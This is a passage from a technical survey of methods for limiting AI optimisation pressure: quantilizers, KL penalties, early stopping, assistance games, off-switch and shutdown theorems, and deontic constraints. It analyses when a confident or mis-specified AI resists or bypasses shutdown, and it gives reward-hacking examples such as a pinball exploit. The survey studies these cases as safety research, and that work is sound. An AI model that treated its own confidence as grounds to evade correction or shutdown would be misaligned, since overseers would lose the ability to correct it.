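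An action that makes the cut has probability $p(x)/q$, and one that misses it has probability zero. An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability remains, which is never more than $p(x)/q$. So for every action,

$$Q_q(x) \le \frac{p(x)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(x) \ge 0$ be any cost, including one that the designers never thought of. Multiplying both sides by $c(x)$ and adding up over all actions gives

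$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_x Q_q(x)\,c(x) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_x p(x)\,c(x) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_p[c].$$

The expected harm from a quantilizer that samples from the top 10 per cent of its base distribution is at most ten times the expected harm from sampling the whole distribution. The proof assumes only that harm is never negative, so it does not require knowing which actions are harmful.

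*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drawing an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, and the proxy mistakenly gives its highest score to the only disastrous one. A maximiser picks that plan every time, but a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ picks it one time in 100.

The reservoir example has only three plans, so the protection is much weaker. Suppose the base distribution gives each plan a probability of one third, and $q = 2/3$. The quantilizer discards No change, which has the lowest recorded total, and chooses Moderate or Extreme with equal probability. A plan's loss is the amount by which its true total falls short of 15, the best available.

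| Plan | Cost | Base | Quantilizer | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Extreme | 5 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Expected cost | | 2.67 | 2.5 | 5 |

The guarantee is $2.67 \times 3/2 = 4.0$, well above the actual cost of 2.5. The quantilizer halves the maximiser's loss but does only slightly better than choosing at random. A smaller $q$ would have done worse. At $q = 1/2$, for instance, the Extreme plan gets a probability of two thirds and the expected cost rises to 3.33. The authority could not have worked out the best $q$ without knowing the true totals.

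### When the guarantee is worth having

Taylor also showed that no other strategy improves on this trade-off. If a strategy makes some action much more likely than the base does, that action may be the one with the hidden cost. *when to use quantilization*, a forum post, points out that a common compromise fails for the same reason. The compromise is to subtract a penalty from the score of each unusual action and then pick the highest scorer. This still selects a single action, and the hidden cost of one action can be arbitrarily large.

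*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers what happens when the omitted effects can be good as well as bad. It assumes that the average loss from these effects in people's demonstrations stays within a fixed limit, because a teacher who forgets to mention a mistake still shouldn't keep making it. If the omitted effects can only be harmful, quantilizing gives the best guaranteed performance. If the harm is limited but the benefit is not, either pure maximising or pure imitation gives a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation gives any guarantee, because a few hugely beneficial actions in the demonstrations may be offsetting many harmful ones, and a quantilizer could discard the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones.

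Carey then tested the method on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately poor proxy. In one, the agent had to make a one-legged robot hop forward, but the proxy measured how far it leaned, so the maximiser leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely. Quantilizers beat the maximisers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only on the hopping task, with $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so the theory did not predict where the method would help. These are small experiments on old algorithms, but imitation is the right comparison, because quantilizing adds risk without benefit if it does no better than the imitation it starts from.

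### Penalising divergence from a base policy

Developers of language models usually limit pressure in another way. They train the model to score well on the proxy but subtract a penalty for moving away from a base model, typically the model as it was before this training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,p) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{p(x)},$$

and training looks for the distribution $P$ that maximises

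$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[g] - D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,p).$$

Marklund and colleagues prove that the only solution is $P(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\lambda g(x)}$. This is the Boltzmann optimiser from the first section with $k = \lambda$, so weakening the penalty is the same as raising the optimisation pressure.

They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' law. The base is an even mixture of the uninformed policies that achieve the contemporary value $V_0$. If there is some chance that these policies differ in true value, then however few bits the designer can convey, there is a proxy within that limit and a pressure $\lambda > 0$ for which the system does better than $V_0$. The proof builds the proxy from a faint copy of the true reward plus a large amount of random noise. When the pressure is close to zero, the noise cancels out on average but the faint signal does not, so a small increase from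 zero helps.

The theorem guarantees only that some pair of proxy and pressure works well. It gives no method for finding the pressure, and it does not cover every proxy. By the same calculation, the first increase in pressure on a given proxy helps exactly when $g$ and $f$ have a positive covariance under the base. In the reservoir example, the covariance between recorded and true totals is $-2$, so every positive $\lambda$ gives a worse result than choosing at random. The quantilizer produced a small gain there because it treats all plans above its cut-off alike, whereas the Boltzmann rule always favours Extreme over Moderate.

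### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty limits only the average departure from the base, so it can fail in a way that a quantilizer cannot. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with very little KL divergence from the base while achieving no more true value than the base.

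For example, suppose true value lies between 0 and 1, and the proxy overstates it by more than $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ under the base. Outputs whose value the proxy overstates by more than a million then have a total probability of one in a trillion. Consider a policy that follows the base 99.9 per cent of the time and otherwise produces one of those outputs. Its divergence from the base is at most $0.001 \times \ln(10^{12})$, or about 0.03, which is too small for almost any penalty to prevent. Its expected proxy reward rises by about 1,000 or more, while its expected true value changes by at most 0.001.

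The trade-off is far less favourable when errors are light-tailed. If the probability of an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, the same manoeuvre would produce a divergence of about 1,000.

The average is unchanged, but once in every thousand attempts the policy now produces something that the base would produce once in a trillion. If some of those outputs are disasters too severe to represent on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty has done almost nothing to prevent them. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ could make them at most ten times as likely as the base does, however high their scores.

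Whether this happens in practice depends on the reward. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, so the failure their theorem describes is possible, but they did not observe it. They warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed error, since heavy tails are common in real-world quantities.

### Stopping early

Early stopping limits pressure by ending the training before the system has fully exploited the proxy. The standard evidence for it comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large "gold" reward model play the part of human judgement, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and then optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell. For a method that samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the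 highest proxy score, the curve was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}},$$

which peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. A KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

The experiment used models much smaller than today's, and its constants do not carry over to other systems. The researchers could also read the gold score at any moment and see where the peak was, which developers cannot do in deployment. When real people are the standard, developers have to collect fresh judgements throughout training to find the peak, and those judgements must be able to detect the flaw that the system is exploiting. *Embedded Agency* adds that a system's own optimisation may begin to work against the measure only once it is powerful enough.

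A system that keeps the best of $n$ samples can return an answer $x$ only if $x$ is among them, which has probability at most $n\,p(x)$. By the same argument as before, its expected cost is at most $n$ times that of the base distribution, the same bound as for a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$.

### Where a safe base comes from

All these guarantees are relative to the base distribution, so they are inadequate if the base is already unacceptably harmful. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from but gives no general answer. Human behaviour is the usual suggestion. Bizarre strategies, such as seizing resources or resisting shutdown, are rare in it, and a quantilizer can make them at most $1/q$ times as common. A quantilizer also never takes an action that has zero probability under the base, so the base can be used to prohibit actions entirely. But human behaviour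 includes fraud and carelessness, and a language model trained on human text only approximates it.

The bound also limits how often a quantilizer succeeds. Suppose one human attempt in a million would solve a problem. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would solve it in at most one attempt in 100,000. Solving it reliably would require a $q$ of about one in a million, and the guarantee would then allow a million times the base's expected cost. Quantilizing therefore suits tasks that people already do fairly well, and helps little with problems no one knows how to solve.

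### Repeated choices

Rare harms add up over many decisions. If the base causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ may cause one in every 10,000 decisions. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 per cent under the base and could reach 63 per cent under the quantilizer.

The problem gets worse when the harm depends on a combination of choices, as when one step disables an alarm and a later step causes the fault it would have caught. Ten successive choices at $q = 0.1$ can make a particular sequence up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the base. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it generalises from a case in which the costs of separate decisions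 are independent, which they are not in the alarm example.

Designers can instead quantilize once, over whole plans. The factor of $1/q$ then applies to the entire sequence, but this leaves little room for improvement at each step. For ten independent and equally important steps, an overall $q$ of 0.1 allows about as much selection as keeping the top 79 per cent of actions at every step.

### The price of restraint

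*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits on the amount of optimisation for this reason. Such limits restrict all of a system's planning and execution, so the paper expects a significant loss of performance and does not expect the method to be cost-effective. Marklund and colleagues treat the loss of value as an open problem.

Competition makes the loss in performance harder to accept. A developer who limits optimisation bears all of that loss, while much of the benefit of avoiding a disaster goes to other people. Rivals who optimise harder may look better for as long as the proxy and true values still rise together. A limit that binds everyone would remove that disadvantage, but it would need a common measure of optimisation pressure. Neither $q$ nor KL divergence provides one, since each measures distance from a particular base distribution, and developers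 start from different ones.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives a more hopeful assessment of limiting the kind of optimisation. In myopic training, developers never update the system on outcomes beyond a short horizon, so it has no incentive to prepare an elaborate exploit that yields reward only later. The paper cites 2025 experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this method, combined with approval from an overseer, avoided multi-step reward hacking by language-model agents, including on a software task where the agent writes tests before code. This protects against long schemes, but the system can still use an exploit that yields reward within a single step, and the approval that replaces later rewards is itself a proxy.

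### Several people, one objective

None of these methods requires a theory of how to combine people's preferences. A quantilizer needs only a ranking of the options, however that ranking was produced. If the water authority counts the farmers' points three times, Extreme and Moderate are still the top two options, and the quantilizer with $q = 2/3$ still chooses between them with equal probability.

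The cost bound does apply to each group separately, because it holds for any non-negative cost. The fishers can measure their loss on their own scale, as the shortfall from the 4 points they get under No change. Their expected loss is 1.67 under the base, so the bound limits it to 2.5 under the quantilizer, and no one has to compare a fisher's point with a farmer's. But their expected loss does reach 2.5, because the quantilizer has discarded the only plan under which they lose nothing. The farmers' expected shortfall from their own best plan falls from 3 to 1.5.

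## Keeping the system uncertain about what people want

A quantilizer or a KL penalty leaves a wrong objective in place and makes the system pursue it less hard. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that designers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he proposes machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine has a reason to watch people, ask them questions and let them stop it, because this helps it learn what they want. In the notation used so far, the machine aims to satisfy the true values $f$ and assigns a probability to each of many candidates for $f$.

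### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a formal model, which researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a machine act in the same world. In each round both see the state $s$, choose actions $a^H$ and $a^R$, and receive the same payoff,

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta).$$

The parameter $\theta$ describes what the human wants. The human knows it and the machine does not, though both know how likely each value of $\theta$ was at the start. Each also sees what the other does, so the machine can learn from the human's actions. If $b(\theta)$ is its current probability for $\theta$, then after seeing the human take action $a^H$ it moves to

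$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta),$$

where $\pi^H$ is its model of how a person with those values would act. For example, suppose that people who want coffee fill the kettle 80 per cent of the time, that people who want juice do so 10 per cent of the time, and that the machine starts with even odds. When it sees someone fill the kettle, its probability for coffee rises to 8/9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this belief and the current state contain everything the machine needs from the past in order to act optimally.

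The game differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in two ways. First, the machine tries to get coffee for a person who wants it, whereas a machine that inferred the person's reward function and adopted it as its own would try to get coffee for itself. Second, the person has a reason to teach the machine what they value. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, and the machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta = 0.52$, someone who ignored the machine would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The machine would infer that paperclips are worth more and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the machine infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

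Uncertainty about the reward helps only if people can still teach the machine more about it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that a machine unable to learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average of its candidate rewards, so it maximises a single fixed objective.

### Why an uncertain machine accepts an off switch

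In the off-switch game, a machine is considering an action that is worth $U$ to the human. The machine has only a probability distribution over $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A rational human who knows $U$ lets it go ahead exactly when $U \ge 0$, so waiting is worth $\max(U, 0)$. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

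$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

Since $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ or 0, its average is never less than $\mathbb{E}[U]$ or 0, so the gain is never negative. The gain is positive whenever the machine thinks the action might help but might also do harm, and zero if the machine is certain whether the action will help or harm.

The argument depends on the human's choice being informative about $U$. If a random event such as lightning controlled the switch instead, waiting would be worth only a fraction of $\mathbb{E}[U]$, and the machine could always do at least as well by acting or stopping immediately.

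Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example of Russell's. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that she approves, and a booking she approves is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The assistant still asks, but it gains only 0.5 by doing so, compared with 8 in the first case.

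The reservoir example works the same way. Suppose the town's score for the Extreme plan is recorded as 8 points, and the water authority's machine assigns a probability of 0.9 to that entry being right and 0.1 to the correct entry being 0. The machine can build at once or first ask someone who knows the correct entry.

| Choice | If the record is right | If the record is wrong | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
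| Build Extreme | 18 | 10 | 17.2 |
| Build Moderate | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Ask, then build the better plan | 18 | 15 | 17.7 |

The machine is 90 per cent confident in an entry that is wrong, but it still asks, learns of the error and builds Moderate. A machine that is certain of the record values both asking and building Extreme at 18, so it gains nothing by asking, and even a slight penalty for asking would stop it from doing so.

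### When people make mistakes

People sometimes press the switch when they shouldn't, or fail to press it when they should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with Boltzmann rationality, so the human approves the action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is $1/\beta$ in the earlier notation, so a larger $\tau$ means more mistakes. If the machine's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain from waiting becomes

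$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains because approval depends on value, and this gain grows with the machine's uncertainty. The second term is what the machine would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random.

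A machine that is confident about what people want will therefore bypass its off switch when the human is unreliable. Sometimes this is the right thing to do, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

In the reservoir example, suppose that the answer is wrong with probability $e$. A wrong answer costs 3 points if the record is right, because the machine builds Moderate instead of Extreme, and 5 points if the record is wrong. Asking is then worth

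$$17.7 - e\,(0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 5) = 17.7 - 3.2e,$$

so the machine asks only if $e$ is below about 0.16. If it is 99 per cent sure of the record, it asks only if $e$ is below about 0.017. A machine that is certain expects to lose $3e$ by asking. The more confident a machine is in a mistake, the more reliable people have to be before it will let them correct it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the machine produces the most value when its uncertainty about what people want matches the evidence. Being more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it ineffective, and it loses more value when it has more actions to choose from.

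Neth makes two objections to the hope that uncertainty will guarantee deference. One is that a machine may not value learning. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision foreseeably worse, but his proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Designers might prefer a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such a machine can refuse information that might mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a machine that recognises this should give some probability to updating wrongly. In some decisions, it will then expect to do better by refusing free information.

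The other objection is that even a machine that values learning may not expect to learn people's true preferences, because people lie, deceive themselves, and answer strategically. In the version of the hotel example with values from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth $40.5 - 41\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that Alice's answer is misleading. The assistant therefore stops asking once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

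Letting the machine hear the answer and then decide for itself does not solve this problem. By Good's theorem, it never expects to lose by hearing the answer, but it may not act on it. Suppose $e = 0.2$ in the reservoir example and someone tells the machine that the record is wrong. The machine still assigns a probability of about 0.69 to the record being right, so it builds Extreme anyway.

Neth agrees that a machine shouldn't defer when it is probably right, provided that its initial probabilities are reasonable. But writing down a good prior over human preferences is presumably as hard as writing down a good reward function, which the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from doing. This seems to rule out a guarantee of deference, since an error rate of 1 or 2 per cent would be low for human answers in many settings. It is less clear how often a machine with a sensible prior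 would wrongly refuse to defer. Neth sees no reason to expect this to be rare, and stresses that one irreversible mistake could be enough.

### When the machine knows more than the human

In the off-switch game, the human knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and finds that a machine acting optimally sometimes avoids shutdown, even though it shares the human's payoff and the human is perfectly rational.

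A constructed case shows how this can happen. A machine has inspected a dam and knows whether the foundations are sound. An official knows whether the town is short of water. Each possibility is equally likely, and neither can tell the other what they know. Raising the dam is worth:

| | Town short of water | Town has enough |
|---|---|---|
| Sound foundations | 10 | 2 |
| Weak foundations | 2 | −10 |

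If the machine always asks, the official learns nothing about the foundations. Raising the dam is worth an average of 6 when the town is short of water and −4 when it has enough, so the official approves only in the first case, and the expected payoff is 3. If the machine instead raises the dam without asking when the foundations are sound, and asks only when they are weak, the official can treat the question as a sign of weak foundations. The official still approves only if the town is short of water, but the expected payoff rises to 3.5. The machine bypasses the official because the official would sometimes veto a good plan for lack of information.

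If the machine could report whether the foundations were sound, it could always ask and still get a payoff of 3.5. Garber and colleagues prove that more communication never lowers the payoff the human and machine can achieve together, but a limited amount can make the machine defer less. A rational human is therefore not enough to give the machine an incentive to defer, and that incentive is weakest where AI systems know things their overseers cannot check.

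### When the true values are not among the hypotheses

A machine can learn only about possibilities its designers allowed for. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows the effect of a single programming error. In one of the paper's games, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the machine calculates the risky action's worth as $2 + 52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54.

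The faulty machine prefers the risky action whatever it learns about $\theta$. It also ignores an order to shut down, because it expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from stopping. The fault coincides with $\theta = 1$ in 5 per cent of cases. The human loses 50 in each of these, or 2.5 averaged over all cases, which is more than the human can gain from all the other cases combined.

Carey then considers a machine with a hard-coded instruction to obey shutdown orders. The human can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it does something else, which yields an average of 0.9. This works only if the machine cannot avoid the states in which the human can press the button. Rewarding the machine for shutting down does not reliably help. If the reward is large, the machine shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward equals what the machine would expect from continuing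 after it reaches the button, even a small benefit from avoiding the button will make the machine avoid it. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on something like one small, verified module rather than on a flawless prior and reward model.

The *Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay from MIRI, generalises the difficulty. Suppose that a machine considers three candidates for human values, and the true values are not among them. It starts to act on the first candidate and sees its programmers try to switch it off, which it takes as evidence that one of the other two is correct. If those two call for very different outcomes, and the machine expects people to achieve fairly good results by the standard of whichever is correct, it may judge that being switched off is better than guessing between them.

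But the machine could also stay on, study people until it knows which candidate fits them best, and then act on that one. A machine that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown now. Once it has learned all it can, any remaining uncertainty no longer affects its behaviour, and it acts like a maximiser with a fixed and mistaken objective.

Designers might try to prevent this by making the machine believe that it can never learn what people want. That belief would be true only if human behaviour revealed little about human values, but the case for deferring assumed that people act on their values fairly well. Both could hold if people can do reasonably well by all the remaining candidate values at once, but then the machine can probably do even better by them.

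In the reservoir example, suppose that Moderate would flood a village downstream, a loss of 6 points that nobody recorded. Moderate's true total is then 9, so leaving the reservoir alone, at 12, is better. The machine considers only two hypotheses, that the town's entry is right or that it is wrong. Under both, making no change is worth 12 and Moderate is worth 15. When the authority protests, the machine becomes surer that the town's entry is wrong and builds Moderate. If shutting the machine down means making no change, the machine expects to lose at least 3 points by allowing the shutdown.

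*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, relays a 2022 exchange in which Russell defended his approach against Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Russell argued that a method for learning values is a real advance over writing them down, just as an algorithm that provably finds the square root of a trillion-digit number is much better than a guess. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is probably far simpler than the values themselves. But he said that nobody has such a rule, and that a machine with a wrong one would learn the wrong values and then refuse to be shut down. Russell also maintained that the machine would accept shutdown, because it would start from a weak prior and move only gradually towards a conclusion.

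Much of this disagreement depends on how broad the prior is. People's protests can raise the probability of the true values if the prior gives them some probability to begin with, but no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Carey doubts that designers can make the prior broad enough, since the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and exact reasoning over all possible value functions is intractable. Designers would have to rely on approximations, and an error in these could again rule out the true values.

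### Preferences about being shut down

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley asks which preferences would lead any capable agent to interfere with its shutdown button, and he proves three theorems.

According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause the press. The main assumptions are that the agent looks at least one step ahead, has transitive preferences that do not depend on which other options are available, prefers a higher chance of what it wants, and does not object to interfering with the button as such.

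Thornley's second theorem shows that it is hard to build an agent that has complete preferences and doesn't care whether anyone presses the button. If an agent with complete preferences lacks a preference between two options, anything better than one is also better than the other. Suppose the agent prefers discovering more facts to fewer. It might discover from 0 to 5 facts in a short run, which ends when someone presses the button, or from 0 to 5 in a long run. That gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long run. The agent can be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it is indifferent in at most 6 pairs and cares which run it gets in at least 30.

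The third theorem shows that an agent willing to wait for larger rewards will also give up something now to influence the button later. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and treats a shutdown tomorrow as equivalent to a day without discoveries. It will then sacrifice the 50 facts if this prevents the shutdown. Patience makes agents more useful, but it also makes them willing to sacrifice more to control the button.

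Uncertainty about human values does not by itself exempt a machine from these theorems. The machine in the off-switch game, when it trusts the human, seems to escape the first one because its choice affects more than the probability of a press, which is all the choice can affect in Thornley's setting. Leaving the switch alone also improves what the machine can expect if it continues, because it then continues only with the approval of someone who knows what the action is worth. That advantage disappears once the machine has nothing left to learn.

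Thornley finds no assumption that designers can clearly give up while keeping the agent both useful and safe to shut down. They could train the agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button, but the training might cover only the methods they had thought of, or the dislike might be too weak when much is at stake. He is exploring agents with incomplete preferences.

### Solving larger games

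Even a well-specified assistance game is hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced it to a standard problem of planning under uncertainty, but such problems are also very difficult, and for years researchers applied the theory mostly to small examples.

In 2025 Laidlaw and colleagues presented AssistanceZero. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a paper on when to call for human oversight, describes it as the first scalable approach. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that plans moves in board games by searching ahead, by adding a neural network that predicts the human's actions and the rewards. The resulting assistant helped effectively in the building game Minecraft, where the human could have any of more than $10^{400}$ goals. No computer could store a separate probability for each goal, so the system has to approximate them. This is good evidence that the computation can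 scale. It does not address the problem of missing hypotheses, because even an enormous set of goals may leave out the one a person has.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for a simpler game. In each of $T$ rounds, the human has one of a finite number of preferences. The human acts, the assistant responds after seeing the action but not the preference, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. With ten preferences and ten actions for each player, there are $10^{20}$ such pairs, too many to check one by one.

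Their algorithms run in polynomial time and obtain at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the best pair's total reward, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the two players share a random string at the start, the shortfall grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

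The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The human has to follow a learning algorithm designed for the game. The human's preferences may change, but the whole sequence is fixed in advance, so the assistant can't influence them. The assistant also sees the true reward after every round, which removes much of the original problem. A water authority that could see the true total after trying a plan would find the error in its records the first time it built Extreme.

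Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which one human action can reveal the goal. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. For shape A, the only correct next move is to place a block at the side. For shape B, the person can place it either at the side or on top. An ordinary inverse method assumes that someone building B chooses between the two moves at random. If the robot's initial probability for A is $b$, then after seeing a block at the side it moves to

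$$\frac{2b}{1+b},$$

which is below one half whenever $b$ is less than one third. A person who wants A then has no move that stops the robot from building B, however rationally the robot assumes people act.

The robot can solve this by assuming that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would make the unambiguous move of placing the block on top, so the robot infers that someone who places it at the side wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in the class of games they study, one round of this reasoning leads to an optimal pair of strategies.

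The robot still relies on a model of human behaviour, and other researchers have warned that such methods may be more sensitive to errors in that model. Someone who wants B but places the block at the side without thinking would mislead this robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that even when the model is inaccurate, the robot responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome. Whether any such model can recover people's values from their behaviour is a further question.

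### More than one person

Everything so far involves a single human with a single $\theta$. In the reservoir example, "asking first" meant asking someone who knew the totals. If the machine asks the groups instead, the farmers approve Extreme, the town rejects it in favour of Moderate, and the fishers reject both. The machine also needs a rule for whose shutdown order counts.

In a multi-principal assistance game, one machine serves several people, each of whom knows only their own preferences. The machine's payoff has to combine the people's payoffs, usually by adding them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested a similar extension in their original paper and compared it to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules can give people a reason to reveal what they know.

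The comparison fits because the payoff is no longer shared, so people may gain by misleading the machine. With the town's entry corrected, Moderate beats No change by 15 to 12. If the fishers claim that No change is worth 8 to them instead of 4, its reported total rises to 16 and the machine chooses it. The fishers gain 1 point, while the farmers and the town together lose 4. In the single-human game, such a lie could never benefit the human, because anything that misled the machine would also lower the human's own payoff.

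Fickinger and colleagues, who defined these games in 2020, found a partial remedy. If people reveal their preferences through their own work, and that work provides a large enough share of what they get, they lose more by giving a misleading demonstration than they can gain from the machine's response. Fishers would have less reason to exaggerate if doing so meant working for a season as if they valued something they did not.

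Even if everyone answered honestly, there would still be the question of how to combine their preferences, and the standard model takes that rule as given. A machine that learned every group's preferences perfectly would still build Extreme if its designers had given the farmers triple weight. It would have no reason to question the weights unless its designers had also made it uncertain about them.

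## Constraining the system with rules and duties

Maximisers, quantilizers and the machines in assistance games all rank acts by expected value, so a large enough expected gain can justify almost anything. Many people think some acts are wrong whatever they would achieve, such as a surgeon killing one patient to save five others with the organs. Designers can apply this deontological view to a machine by forbidding certain acts and letting it pursue its objective with the acts that remain. A rule is supposed to remove a bad act entirely, whereas a KL penalty or a quantilizer only limits how much more common the act can become.

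### Optimising inside an admissible set

Let $A$ be the set of plans open to the system, $C$ a set of rules, and $A_C$ the admissible set, which contains the plans that satisfy every rule. The system solves

$$\max_{\alpha \in A_C} \mathbb{E}[g(\alpha)].$$

In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) instead express the rules through the value of each plan. A plan that obeys the rules keeps its ordinary value, and a plan that breaks one gets $-\infty$, which no gain can outweigh. They point out that this saves computation because the system can skip the forbidden plans. But each additional person the system considers brings more duties, and each additional step in a plan gives it another chance to break one. The set of admissible plans therefore tends to shrink as the system considers more people and plans further ahead, and it may end up empty.

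Enough reward can outweigh a large finite penalty, but not an absolute rule. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, imagines a delivery robot on a narrow bridge over a dangerous river. Suppose its designers give it −100 for pushing someone into the water and +60 for each rescue. If someone blocks its way to two drowning people, it will push that person in, because one push and two rescues total +20. A robot with an absolute rule against pushing people will wait.

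Outcome-based and action-based objectives can require different behavior even when they concern the same rule. A system that minimizes the total number of broken promises will break one of its own to prevent two by other people, but a system with a duty to keep its promises will not. Dargasz notes that philosophers dispute whether every moral theory can be rewritten as a way of scoring outcomes.

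### Duties in logical form

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. An act is forbidden if there is an obligation not to do it, and permitted if it is not forbidden. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a version that can also express probabilities. In their notation, one duty from their experiments becomes

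$$\otimes[\alpha\ \text{cstit}: P_{\ge 0.85}(\neg \text{hazard}\ \mathcal{U}\ \text{goal})].$$

This means "Agent α ought to see to it that, with probability at least 0.85, it reaches the goal and stays out of the hazard until then." Here $\neg$ means "not", $\mathcal{U}$ means "until", and "stit" abbreviates "sees to it that".

In this logic, an agent ought to bring about whatever would hold if it acted optimally, as measured by a second reward function that represents duty. Engineers state the duty directly as a formula and never write that function down. Makarova and Abbas concede that the account may be circular, because deciding which courses of action deserve the highest score may require a statement of the duty.

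### Constrained policy improvement

Ordinary policy improvement starts from some policy and changes it one state at a time, whenever another action would bring more total reward. Makarova and Abbas add a test that an action must pass first. For a duty with probability threshold $\lambda$, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Find a starting policy that satisfies the duty.
2. Calculate the expected total reward from each state under the current policy.
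3. Calculate $x_s$, the probability of fulfilling the duty from each state $s$ under that policy.
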